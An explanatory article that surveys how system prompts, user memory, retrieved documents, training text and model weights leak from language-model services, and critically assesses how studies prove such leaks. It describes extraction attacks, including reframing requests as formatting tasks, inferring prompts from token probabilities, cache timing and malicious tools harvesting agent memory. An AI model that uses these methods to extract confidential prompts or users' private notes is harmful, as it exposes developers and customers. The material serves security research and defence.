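# What can leak from a language-model application: system prompts, hidden context, retrieved data, training data and parameters, and how each leak is proved

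## What can leak from a language-model application, and where is each thing kept?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Most businesses that use such a model get access to it from a provider, such as OpenAI or Google, which trains and hosts it. The provider sells access through an application programming interface (API), a channel over which other companies' software sends text and gets text back. A developer then uses the API to build a product, such as a tutor or a bank's help desk. In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of the security of such services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement model-as-a-service and note that it combines the property of several parties in a single pipeline.

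Much of what a language-model application holds is valuable or private. Developers write instructions that their customers never see, and applications look up documents, some of them confidential. The model cost its provider a great deal of money, and its training text may include people's phone numbers. A leak occurs when somebody obtains any of these without permission. This can happen through the ordinary chat window. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which plain text queries reliably extracted the hidden instructions of commercial products.

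Proving that a leak took place is harder, because some of the text a language model makes up will look like a secret. Judging a claim requires knowing what supposedly leaked, where it was kept beforehand, and who holds the original.

### One request to a pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. A customer logs in and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Her browser sends that one sentence, but the model receives much more.

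The application starts with the *system prompt*, the instructions the pharmacy's developers wrote to precede every conversation. They cover the assistant's tone, the subjects it should avoid, and when it should send a customer to a doctor. Next the application adds stored notes from this customer's earlier visits, usually called memory, which record that she takes ramipril and is allergic to penicillin. It then searches its *retrieval store*, a collection of patient leaflets, stock lists and internal guidance for pharmacists, and copies out the few passages that best match the question. Answering using such passages is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). If the assistant can use tools, say to look up a prescription, the application also adds descriptions of the tools and whatever they return. The customer's question comes last.

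All this text together is the *context*, and the parts that the customer cannot see are *hidden context*. The application joins the parts end to end, and software cuts the result into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model receives a single row of these numbers. Markers in the row show where the developer's text stops and the customer's begins, but the markers are tokens like the rest. Zhou and colleagues divide the context into the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content, in descending order of privilege, but observe that nothing in current models enforces this division. A question at the end of the row can therefore bring out text from the beginning.

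A little notation makes the next step easier to follow. Let $s$ be the system prompt, $m$ the memory, $r$ the retrieved passages and $u$ the user's message. Leaving tools aside, the context is

$$c = s \oplus m \oplus r \oplus u$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by". The model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training fixed, and $\theta$ stands for all of them. From $c$ and $\theta$ the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the row, and runs the computation again:

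$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

With many current models, the first part of $y$ is *hidden reasoning*, intermediate text that the provider withholds or shows only in summary. Hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, according to work that Zhou and colleagues cite. The developer pays for these hidden tokens but cannot check the count. The answer comes after the reasoning and is the only part the customer gets to read.

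The two formulas also show why context and training data leak differently. The application supplies $c$ with every request. If the customer asks a follow-up question, the application sends the instructions and notes again, along with the earlier exchange, because the parameters have kept none of it. The training text appears in neither formula. The provider used it to set $\theta$ and could then delete every copy without changing the model's answers. A forum post about ibuprofen in the training text survives only as a slight effect on the model's many parameters. Often nobody can recover the wording from that effect, but sometimes the parameters encode a passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it, which is called *memorisation*.

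So the pharmacy can delete a line from its system prompt at noon, and later requests will not contain it. Taking down the forum post does not change $\theta$, so the post's effect remains until the provider changes or retires the parameters.

The provider's software does not always process the whole context afresh. Thousands of requests to the pharmacy's assistant open with the same system prompt, and to avoid processing that opening from scratch each time, the software may cache the intermediate results and reuse them. Traces of the context can therefore remain after the request ends, on machines that the pharmacy does not control. Gu and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and detected this kind of caching at 8 of them. At 7 of the 8, different users shared the cache. A request whose opening is already cached comes back sooner,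 so when the cache is shared, another customer of the same provider can test a guess about someone's prompt by timing the response.

### The five targets

The assistant holds five kinds of thing that an attacker might want.

| Target | Where it sits | Whose it is | How long it lasts | Who knows the true content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's code or configuration, with a copy in every context | The pharmacy, or the provider for any instructions it adds | Until someone edits it | The pharmacy's developers, or the provider for its own additions |
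| Other hidden context | Customer notes in the application's database; tool descriptions in its code; hidden reasoning on the provider's servers | The customer (notes), the pharmacy (tools), the provider (reasoning) | Notes and tool descriptions until someone deletes them; reasoning for one request, or as long as a log of it exists | The pharmacy for notes and tools; the provider for reasoning |
| Retrieved data | The retrieval store, with a few passages copied into the context | The pharmacy, the publishers of leaflets, sometimes patients | In the store until someone removes it; in the context while the application keeps sending it | Whoever runs the store |
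| Training data | The provider's collections of text, and afterwards an effect on the parameters | Authors, publishers, people whom the text mentions | As long as the parameters stay in use, even if the text itself is gone | The provider, if it kept the text |
| Parameters | The provider's servers | The provider | Until the provider retires that version | The provider |

No single party can confirm every row. The pharmacy's developers can open their own configuration file, but they cannot tell what was in the training text. They may not even know which parameters produced an answer. Zhou and colleagues report an audit from mid-2024 in which Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that served Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta has released. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the outputs followed a different distribution from that of Meta's own weights. A pharmacy that buys access through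 a reseller can confirm even less, since it has only the reseller's word for which company's model it gets.

Other arrangements would change the table's entries. Banks and hospitals often have the model run in an environment they control or audit, so the parameters are kept outside the provider's premises. If the pharmacy paid to have the model *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a smaller set of texts such as its own past chats, those chats would belong in the training-data row, and the pharmacy would hold the originals. Zhou and colleagues judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk than general training text because the sets are small and heavily duplicated.

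One document can also belong in two rows. The ibuprofen leaflet is in the pharmacy's retrieval store and probably also on the public web, where a provider may have collected it for training. If the assistant recites the leaflet, you can't tell from the words alone which copy they came from.

### Terms for what an attacker gets, and for checking it

*Extraction* means obtaining an exact or nearly exact copy of the target that can be compared with the original. An outsider has extracted the assistant's instructions if they get it to print text that matches the pharmacy's file line by line. The usual definition for training data is strict and requires the attacker to find an input that makes the model output part of the training set verbatim.

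*Reconstruction* produces an approximation inferred from how the system behaves. For example, a visitor notices that the assistant refuses every question about pets and writes down "do not discuss veterinary medicines". He may well have the rule right, but he has put it in his own words.

*Membership inference* determines only whether a given text is in a training set, a retrieval store or a prompt, and the attacker must already have the text. For example, a wholesaler with a copy of a price memo might work out that the memo is in the pharmacy's retrieval store. That would be commercially useful to know, even though the attack reveals no new text.

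*Ground truth* is the actual target, known independently of the attack. For the system prompt, it is the pharmacy's configuration file as it stood at the time of the request.

*Confabulation* is plausible text that the model makes up and presents as the hidden material. If a user asks for its instructions, the assistant might answer that it must be polite and must not diagnose illnesses. Nearly any pharmacy would write rules like these, so the model may have made them up.

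A *canary* is a unique random string that a tester plants in one place, so that if it appears in an output, the tester can tell where it leaked from. For example, the pharmacy could put a random twenty-character code in one stock list and nowhere else.

A *negative control* is the same test run where the target is known to be absent. Here, the tester asks the same questions of a copy of the assistant that has no system prompt. If the copy also produces supposed instructions, a positive result on the real assistant is weak evidence of a leak, because that text may be invented too.

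### How existing taxonomies divide the field

Researchers and standards bodies have classified these attacks many times, but few of them group the attacks by target. Zhou and colleagues divide a service into five layers: the supply of the model, the software that runs it, the interface, the assembly of the context, and the output. The provider normally operates the first three and the developer the fourth. Across these layers they draw five trust boundaries, which separate the client from the interface, one customer of the provider from another, the privileged from the unprivileged parts of the context, the customer from the provider, and the provider from its own suppliers. These boundaries classify leaks by route, so the same target can fall under more than one. For example, the pharmacy's system prompt can cross the boundary inside the context when a visitor asks for it, or the boundary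 between customers when another customer times the cache.

The paper's six classes of asset are closer to the five targets. Two of them, the model's intended behaviour and the service's computing resources, are things an attacker would subvert or use up. The other four are model assets, application assets (system prompts and tool definitions), user data, and training and customisation data. The last class includes retrieval stores, so it combines data that require different proof of a leak. Somebody can open a leaflet in the store and read its exact text, whereas training text may no longer exist anywhere. Hidden reasoning has no class of its own, and the paper treats it mainly as something that customers pay for. System-prompt extraction, training-data extraction, retrieval-store leakage and model copying get separate entries only in the paper's finer list of 25 attack classes. That list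 also shows that the evidence on retrieval-store leakage and membership inference is thin, because none of the representative studies of either tested a production service.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by direction. Model-to-data attacks recover training text or infer whether a given text was in the training data, and model-to-model attacks copy a model. This correctly separates training data from parameters. But a system prompt is neither, and no attack named under the survey's four directions targets a prompt or a retrieved passage.

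Security staff are more likely to work from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The 2025 edition, which Zhou and colleagues used in their comparison of standards, had a category called "system prompt leakage". OWASP (2026) has since replaced that edition, and the category is now "hidden context exposure", ranked eighth according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The security vendor SecureFlag says the new category covers the system prompt, retrieved text and tool descriptions, whether an attacker has extracted, inferred or reconstructed them. A finding in this category can therefore concern any of the first three rows of the table, and the evidence for it can be a verbatim copy or a good guess.

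The OWASP Top 10 now barely covers model parameters. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* recounts that "model theft" was a category until the 2025 edition removed it. Zhou and colleagues read that edition as putting the copying of a model through its API under "unbounded consumption", a category mostly about runaway costs. None of the ten categories that SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists for the 2026 edition is named "model theft" either. Zhou and colleagues also find that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's profile for generative AI addresses data privacy directly but the confidentiality of models only indirectly.

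MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques called *ATLAS* (2026). The July 2026 version has separate entries for an attacker who collects a model's answers and trains a functional copy on them, and for one who has complete knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. It also lists ordinary theft from databases and document stores, which an attacker could use to steal the contents of the pharmacy's retrieval store without sending the assistant a message.

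The catalogue makes fewer distinctions for system prompts. MITRE's entry *Extract LLM System Prompt* covers both a prompt that the model disclosed after *prompt injection* (input that overrides the developer's instructions) and a prompt that the attacker read in a configuration file. The two differ as evidence, because a live configuration file contains the actual prompt, while the model's version could be entirely made up.

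The phrase "model extraction" causes more confusion than any of these. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for three different things. Three testers could each report a successful model extraction against the pharmacy's assistant and mean different attacks. One might have trained a cheap model on ten thousand of the assistant's answers, which harms the provider. Another might have got it to print a stranger's phone number from the training text, which harms the stranger. The third might have obtained a copy of the system prompt, which harms the pharmacy.

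The survey's own formulas show how little the three results have in common. Its threat model describes only the cheap model: an attacker trains a surrogate to match the target's outputs, and one checks success by comparing the two models' answers. For training data the survey defines the haul as

$$E(M) = \{\, d \in D_{\text{train}} : \exists\, p \in P,\ \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \,\}$$

These are the training records $d$ for which some query $p$ produces an output similar enough to $d$, with $\tau$ as the threshold. Checking this requires the training set, or at least the record in question. In the survey, an attacker trying to recover a prompt $P^*$ looks for the text most similar to it among all texts that make the model behave as $P^*$ does on a set of test questions. The attacker can compare the behaviour but can't compute the similarity, because that requires $P^*$, which the pharmacy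 holds.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the term can cover training data because the text comes directly out of the model. That is fair for training data, which the parameters did encode, but not for the system prompt, which was never in the parameters and only passed through the context. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second survey by the same six authors, defines a model extraction attack more narrowly, as one that aims to replicate the functionality of the target model. All three testers could file the same report, but under this definition only the one with the cheap model has carried out a model extraction attack.

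## How can an extracted system prompt be shown to be real?

Suppose a visitor asks the pharmacy's assistant for its instructions and gets half a page of text. The text names the assistant, lists some duties and ends with a rule about doses for children. The model may have copied all of this from the system prompt, or it may have paraphrased the prompt and left out some rules. It may also have made up the rule about children.

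The three answers look alike because the model produces each of them the same way, by picking likely tokens. Polished wording doesn't show that a prompt is real either. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) points out that models can write plausible prompts about as good as those people write.

Outsiders cannot check the pharmacy's configuration file, so they need other evidence. From strongest to weakest, it can take these forms:

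1. The extracted text matches a copy that somebody obtained in another way. The developer may have published the prompt, or a third party may have recovered it from the software itself.
2. The same method recovers a prompt that the tester wrote and planted in a similar application. This shows that the method can work, although its result on the real target could still be wrong.
3. Several separate attempts produce the same text.
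4. The model states that the text is its system prompt. That statement is also model output, and the model could have made it up along with the rest.

A matching product name, date or odd phrase is stronger evidence than a matching generic rule, because it is less likely to match by chance.

### Tests with known prompts

Early reports of extracted prompts came mostly from users who posted what they had obtained from Bing Chat or GitHub Copilot Chat but rarely had the original to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues began systematic testing by building services whose prompts they already knew. They used 853 test prompts: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 role descriptions from a public list. They ran these on eleven models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, sent up to 105 extraction requests per prompt,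 and compared the answers with the originals.

The comparison needs a rule for what counts as a match. Their stricter rule, *exact match*, requires every sentence of the prompt $p$ to appear word for word somewhere in the guess $g$. The looser one uses *ROUGE-L*, a measure that researchers first developed for judging summaries. It finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the prompt:

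$$R(p,g)=\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|}$$

Zhang and colleagues count 90% or more as an approximate match. Many later papers use *embedding similarity* instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector $e$, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p,g)=\frac{e_p\cdot e_g}{\|e_p\|\,\|e_g\|}$$

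These measures can give very different results. Suppose the pharmacy's prompt contains this twenty-word rule: "Do not suggest a dose for anyone under sixteen unless a pharmacist has already checked the customer's notes for allergies."

| Guess | Exact match | ROUGE-L, counting words | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence without the word "not" | No | 95% | No, it now permits what the rule forbids |
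| "Only give dosing advice for children if a pharmacist has looked at their file for allergies." | No | 30% | Roughly |
| "Be polite and tell customers to see a doctor or pharmacist about serious symptoms." | No | 10% | No |

The reversed rule passes the 90% threshold, but the good paraphrase fails. An embedding model would probably give both high scores, and the third guess a score not much lower, because all three are about customers, medicine and pharmacists.

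Similar errors occur in the real data. One planted prompt instructed the model to print "Good" for numbers greater than or equal to 0.5. The extracted version had only "greater than", which is wrong for 0.5, but it still passed at 90.9%. Both of the paper's rules also ignore additions, so a guess that contains the whole prompt plus ten invented instructions gets a perfect score.

The reported recovery rate can depend heavily on the rule for counting a prompt as recovered. On a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the same attack recovered 42.5% of prompts by exact match and 94.2% by approximate match. Averaged over the three sources, recovery by approximate match ranged from 67.9% to 95.2% across the eleven models. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

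A real attacker does not have the original prompt, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate whether an extraction is correct. They reasoned that repeated extractions should agree if they copy the same prompt and vary if they are invented. Using prompts set aside for development, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 16,000 examples to predict what share of the true prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. The share of estimates above 90% that were correct, known as precision, exceeded 90% on all three sources for five models and was 80% for a sixth, Alpaca-7B.

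This is good support for treating agreement as evidence, because the classifier learned from cases where the researchers knew the truth. But every service in the experiment had a secret prompt, so the precision figures don't cover a service with no prompt, where the model might invent much the same text each time.

The 2024 revision of the paper includes a test on a commercial product, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted Claude 3's system prompt as it stood on 4 March 2024. Around 13 March, the researchers got the model to output its prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. The versions agreed with one another and largely with the published text, but all of them lacked three of its sentences, including one about stereotyping, and contained a new one about not opening links. Zhang and colleagues consider it plausible that Anthropic had changed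 the prompt in the meantime. That would explain the new sentence well, but the three missing sentences could also be passages the model left out every time. Only Anthropic's own copy of the prompt from 13 March could show which happened.

A planted prompt can also contain canaries. For *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi wrote 80 system prompts for banks, hospitals and other settings, each with made-up secrets such as access keys. They kept the 46 prompts that all seven test models refused to disclose when asked directly, then reframed the requests as formatting tasks.

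Sahu and colleagues score leaks much less precisely than they plant prompts. A judge model is given the original prompt and decides only whether there was a leak. A full copy, a fragment and a paraphrase all count as leaks. The success rates above 90% that they report for some formats therefore measure the share of prompts from which something leaked, not how much of each prompt leaked.

A failed extraction is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that blanked any answer sharing five consecutive tokens with the prompt, and their original attack's success rate fell to zero on the three models they name. They then asked models to disguise the prompt in a way the attacker could undo, and the largest Llama 2 model leaked between 68% and 80% of prompts despite the filter. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*,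 also count semantically equivalent text as leakage, and warn that a low measured rate does not prove that nothing leaked.

### Forty-one reported successes

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on agreement. Their AI agent questioned 41 commercial models, choosing from 28 hand-written conversational techniques and making up to 20 attempts per model. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one API. The paper reports success on all 41, and its abstract claims "full or near-complete system prompt recovery".

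Success here means a consistency score of at least 0.7. The researchers measured the embedding similarity between two answers obtained with the same technique, and between answers obtained with different techniques, and took the average:

$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{sim}_{\text{same technique}}+\mathrm{sim}_{\text{different techniques}}\right)$$

This score does not use the true prompt. The 100% figure also depends on the threshold, since 73.2% of the models pass at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

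The paper's own grading of the extracted text is far more modest. It classes only Grok's extraction (2% of the total) as verbatim. Another 29% count as strong semantic recovery, with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68%, from about 28 of the 41 models, are weak, with a basic identity and generic guidelines. The text extracted from these models is little more than a statement that the model is a helpful, harmless and honest assistant from a certain company.

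Eleven of the 41 models named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different developers depending on the technique, and still passed with a score of 0.77. A developer has no obvious reason to write a competitor's name into its system prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on other companies' model outputs. If they are right, at least the wrong names in the extracted text came from the models' parameters.

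The rest may have come from there too. An API request need not include a system prompt, though the provider or aggregator can add one. *Just Ask* does not state whether the 41 models had system prompts when the researchers questioned them. In one logged attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document. The paper counts that model as a success, with a score of 0.874.

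A model without a prompt could easily give consistent answers, because training can give it a stable way of describing itself. It can even recite guidelines learned in training, as Claude did with the text known as its "soul document". What matters is how much likelier agreement is when the text is really in the prompt:

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{the text is in the prompt})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{the model made it up})}$$

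If this ratio is close to one, agreement provides almost no evidence. The researchers could have estimated the denominator by running a negative control on models without a system prompt, or by comparing each extraction with the prompts of unrelated models, but the paper reports no such baseline. A worked example in its appendix suggests that the ratio could be low. Two answers there have a similarity of 0.891, though the parts the paper prints only name a company and promise helpfulness, safety and honesty.

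Zheng and colleagues defend the method with three comparisons against outside sources. The first uses Grok's system prompt, which xAI has published. The extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the published prompt, no higher than the score for the two generic answers. But the extraction also reproduced the original's policy tags and details of a particular subscription. A model would be unlikely to invent these, though it could have learned them from the published copy.

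They also compared their results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with prompts that others had recovered by decompiling the software. The extracted text for one helper agent scored 0.94 and contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. This is strong evidence that the method recovered the substance of a real prompt.

The remaining comparison is with a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues on the "instruction hierarchy". Most of the extractions contained the ranked priorities and explicit constraints one would expect from that paper. This is weak evidence that the extractions are real, because a model inventing a system prompt would probably include both as well.

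Zheng and colleagues also ran controlled tests in which they planted known prompts. They report a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency of the extracted text and its similarity to the planted prompt, but not the number of data points. A bigger problem is that they built the planted prompts from what they had earlier extracted from the same models. A model that ignored the planted prompt and gave its usual description of itself would therefore have scored well on both measures.

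The missing baseline also affects the paper's results on defences. The average similarity to the planted prompts was 0.719 without protection and 0.587 when the prompt included a description of the extraction techniques. Similarity stayed above 0.5 for every model, so the paper concludes that attackers could still obtain substantial information. Readers can't judge that conclusion without knowing what an unrelated prompt would have scored.

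Tests on two open-source coding tools are more convincing, because the developers' own prompts are public. The basic method scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI. The paper gives similar figures for three closed products, including Cursor, but doesn't explain where it got the true prompts.

The paper acknowledges much of this in its limitations. It says that most of the recovered prompts are descriptions rather than verbatim text, that without a public original the consistency score measures agreement rather than accuracy, and that the results are a snapshot from January 2026. The paper checks the extraction against a published original for only one of the 41 models, Grok.

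### Longer prompts and agents

Newer system prompts can run to thousands of tokens and specify tools, parameters and sequences of steps. Many belong to *agents*, applications in which the model acts for the user, for example by tapping buttons on a phone. The user may then see the action but none of the text that led to it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* that the usual similarity measures fail on agents' system prompts. In their example, the original prompt tells an agent to access a calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks gets a ROUGE-L score of 84 out of 100, while one that keeps the original meaning but lays it out in tagged fields gets 27.

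The paper treats similarity between whole texts as the better measure and adds *structural keyword matching*. A language model lists the distinctive terms in the original prompt, such as roles, tool names and parameters, and the score is the share of those terms that appear in the extracted text. This identifies generic text that scores well on embedding similarity. For example, an older attack on MobileAgent, which operates a phone, produced text that scored 74 out of 100 for sentence similarity but contained none of the keywords.

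A prompt for a warehouse stock bot is an even clearer example. One attack recovered only a blank report form and a request for a product number, yet its sentence similarity score was 83. Another extraction reproduced the bot's tools, steps and output format, but scored only slightly higher, at 85. The keyword scores were much further apart, at 43 for the first and 100 for the second.

An extracted prompt can have a keyword score of 100 and still contain text the model added. The successful extraction included instructions for the stock bot to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, neither of which is in the original. Keyword matching, like ROUGE-L recall, measures only how much of the original the attacker recovered.

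The two measures can differ widely. Across six agents, ExtraHerO, the paper's own attack, scored between 78 and 87 on sentence similarity but between 4 and 77 on keywords. Li and colleagues use a different embedding model from *Just Ask*, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, these results suggest that generic text could have scored quite high in the earlier experiment.

The paper proposes two further tests of what an extracted prompt can do. *Functionality* compares the system's behaviour under the original and extracted prompts. *Adversarial utility* measures how much having the extracted prompt raises the success rate of a later attack.

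An extracted prompt's usefulness in further attacks, or adversarial utility, is a poor test of its authenticity. In the chatbot experiments, an injected instruction succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 41% of the time with prompts from a method that had recovered 0.3% of the keywords on average. The researchers also worded the instruction differently in the two conditions, which may explain some of the increase.

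### Working backwards from answers and probabilities

An attacker can also infer a prompt without asking for it. *output2prompt*, the method with the 0.3% keyword score, collects a system's answers to fixed questions and gives them to a second model trained to produce the prompt that probably led to them. (*Just Ask* calls this method "Zhang", after a different Zhang from the one who began the systematic tests.) The inferred prompt can be fluent but contain almost no specific information. For an agent that taps and swipes on a phone, output2prompt described a tool that assists users with a variety of tasks, and mentioned none of the agent's functions.

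Token probabilities give away much more. The text shows only which token the software picked, while the probabilities show how strongly the context favoured every alternative. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a cheap way to use them. At each step the model computes an internal vector $h$ of $D$ numbers. It multiplies $h$ by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $w_i$ is the row of the matrix that belongs to token $i$, then

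$$\log p_i-\log p_V=(w_i-w_V)\cdot h$$

Each such difference is a weighted sum of the same $D$ numbers, so about $D$ well-chosen differences contain as much information about $h$ as the full list of probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means roughly 4,600 probabilities per step instead of about 100,000.

The saving let Nazir and colleagues use probabilities from many steps of each answer, which helps because some parts of a prompt affect only the later part of an answer. They trained a second model to turn the compressed probabilities into the prompt. With Llama 2 Chat as the target, it recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on probabilities and 21% for output2prompt. The exact recovery rate was about 60% on coding instructions from a different dataset, but only 13% on prompts from conversations with an assistant.

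The attack needs an API that returns probabilities or lets a caller work them out, so a visitor to the pharmacy's website, who gets only text, cannot use it. Even with the probabilities, an attacker without the original prompt cannot tell which reconstructions are exact, because the second model always outputs a fluent prompt. Nazir and colleagues left embedding similarity out of their results because scores in earlier work were so high that the measure seemed saturated.

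Some attackers may not care about the exact wording, as long as their version works. But working alike is a claim about the questions somebody tried. If $s$ is the original, $s'$ the reconstruction and $U$ the set of test questions, it means

$$p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s'\oplus u)\approx p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s\oplus u)\quad\text{for every } u\in U$$

Questions outside $U$ may give quite different results. Li and colleagues compare chatbots on ten general questions, such as what the system's role is. If the pharmacy's prompt contained a rule about a recalled cough syrup, a reconstruction without that rule could still give matching answers to all ten.

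Much of the likeness may also come from the model itself. When Li and colleagues ran agents on extracted prompts, the agents' written responses were fairly similar to the original agent's for every extraction method, even though most of the prompts contained few or none of its keywords. The researchers attributed this to the underlying model's understanding of the task. Most of these agents, however, did not choose the same actions as the original.

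A fair comparison also requires using the same model as the service. Zhang and colleagues ran their extracted prompts on six candidate models and, for each service, picked the model whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 services. Deciding whether a service uses a prompt the tester already has is a separate problem with its own statistical tests.

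A competitor who wants a similar assistant may need only a prompt that works about as well, but a journalist who wants to report that the pharmacy tells its assistant to favour the pharmacy's own brand needs the actual instruction. A reconstruction could contain such a rule just because the assistant recommended that brand in the answers the attacker collected.

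## What other hidden context can leak, and what proves that it did?

The pharmacy can settle a dispute about its system prompt by opening one file, but the rest of the hidden context is harder to check. Notes about a customer change with every visit, the only trace of another user's conversation may be in a server log, and only the provider can read the full reasoning behind an answer. A secret can also affect an answer without any of its words appearing there, which leaves a tester with no leaked text to compare with the original.

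### Stored memory

Some agents store earlier requests and how they handled them, then search these records much as they would a retrieval store. The $k$ records closest to the new request go into the context as examples. An attacker typing requests to the agent can extract only records that this search has retrieved.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One answered clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and the other shopped on a simulated website. The researchers filled each agent's memory with 200 past requests from a hospital or shopping dataset, then sent each agent 30 extraction requests. Because they had filled the memories themselves, they could check everything they extracted against the stored requests.

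They obtained 50 different stored requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. If $R$ is the set of records that the search fetched over $n$ attacks, and $Q$ the set that the attacker extracted, then

$$|Q| \le |R| \le n k$$

The medical agent retrieved four records at a time, so 30 attacks could have retrieved 120 different records. Because the searches overlapped, they retrieved only 55, of which 50 leaked. The shopping agent's searches retrieved 27, of which 26 leaked. Nearly every record that entered the context leaked, and the rest of the stored records stayed safe mainly because the searches never retrieved them.

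How much of an agent's memory leaks depends heavily on how the software measures similarity between requests. The medical agent compared requests by spelling. When the researchers switched it to comparing them by meaning, the same number of attacks extracted as few as 20 requests. Switching the shopping agent from meaning to spelling raised the total from 26 to 46. A tester who reported only that a quarter of the medical memory leaked could therefore easily wrongly suggest that the model had protected the rest.

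Outside an experiment, an attacker who got fifty plausible requests from a hospital's agent could not tell which were genuine, but the hospital could check by searching its database for them.

Many services now tie each memory to one user's account, so that the assistant searches only a customer's own notes when she asks a question. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this stops other users from retrieving her notes, but the notes can still leak through outside tools, because agents often include remembered details in their requests to those tools. If the pharmacy's assistant books a delivery, the courier's tool might receive the customer's penicillin allergy along with her address, even though it needs only the address.

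Gao and colleagues assumed that the developer of such a tool was malicious. In simulations with agents running on GPT-5-mini, the tool collected 80.0% of the records in a user's memory when users' requests could trigger it without limit. When 20 requests triggered it, it collected 47.0%. Calculating these percentages requires knowing the total number of records, which a real attacker would not know.

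None of this has to show up in the chat, so a transcript that shows no leak is poor evidence that a memory is safe. An investigator would need to compare a log of what the agent sent to its tools with the customer's stored notes.

### A relation that no record states

Comparing outputs with stored records works if one of the records contains the secret. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that no single record contains. In one example, a user tells an agent the date of an appointment in one session and mentions the code of the programme she booked in another. Later, the agent comes across a public directory entry explaining that the code stands for counselling at a certain clinic. The three sessions together reveal that she is going to counselling there on that date, though none does so alone. The agent might then mention the counselling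 in something as ordinary as a packing list.

Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. Each has a target relation, written in advance, that links a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date. The researchers accepted a case only if all three validators found that no single session established the link, and at least two recovered the whole relation from the full history.

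Six memory systems then processed the sessions, and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used what they retrieved to do a task that did not require the relation. Its instructions were not to volunteer private facts. Three judge models compared the answers with the target. An answer counted as full disclosure only if it tied the service, the place and the date to the right person, and a case counted only if at least two of its three answers did so.

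The agents disclosed the relation in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full history instead, and zero across 288 cases when it received no history. This negative control rules out lucky guesses and false positives from the judges as the explanation.

The lowest rate, LangMem's 5.9%, is less reassuring than it looks because the system passed on all three details in only 60.2% of trials, having lost some of them when it stored the sessions. In the trials where it passed on all three, 13.8% of answers disclosed the relation, almost the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, the system with the highest rate.

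Searching for the details themselves would also be misleading, because with A-Mem the service, place and date reached the model every time, yet most answers did not combine them. Yang and colleagues tested how much the links between records matter by replacing shared names and identifiers with unrelated labels. In 207 cases where all three details remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for another system, MemGPT.

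A canary in one record would not detect this leak, because the secret is the connection between several records. Detecting it requires writing down that connection beforehand and judging whether an answer states it. MemJoin used language models to judge the answers, which people have not yet checked systematically.

### Another user's conversation

An ordinary software bug can also show one customer part of another's conversation. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library used by ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took the service offline and says it searched its logs to find out who was affected.

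Logs are the right evidence here because they can show which account requested data and whose data the server sent back. The titles also appeared in the list of past chats, which the software fills from a database, so the model could not have made them up. If the pharmacy's assistant instead wrote in an answer that another customer had asked about a rash, a screenshot would not prove a leak, because the model could have invented that customer.

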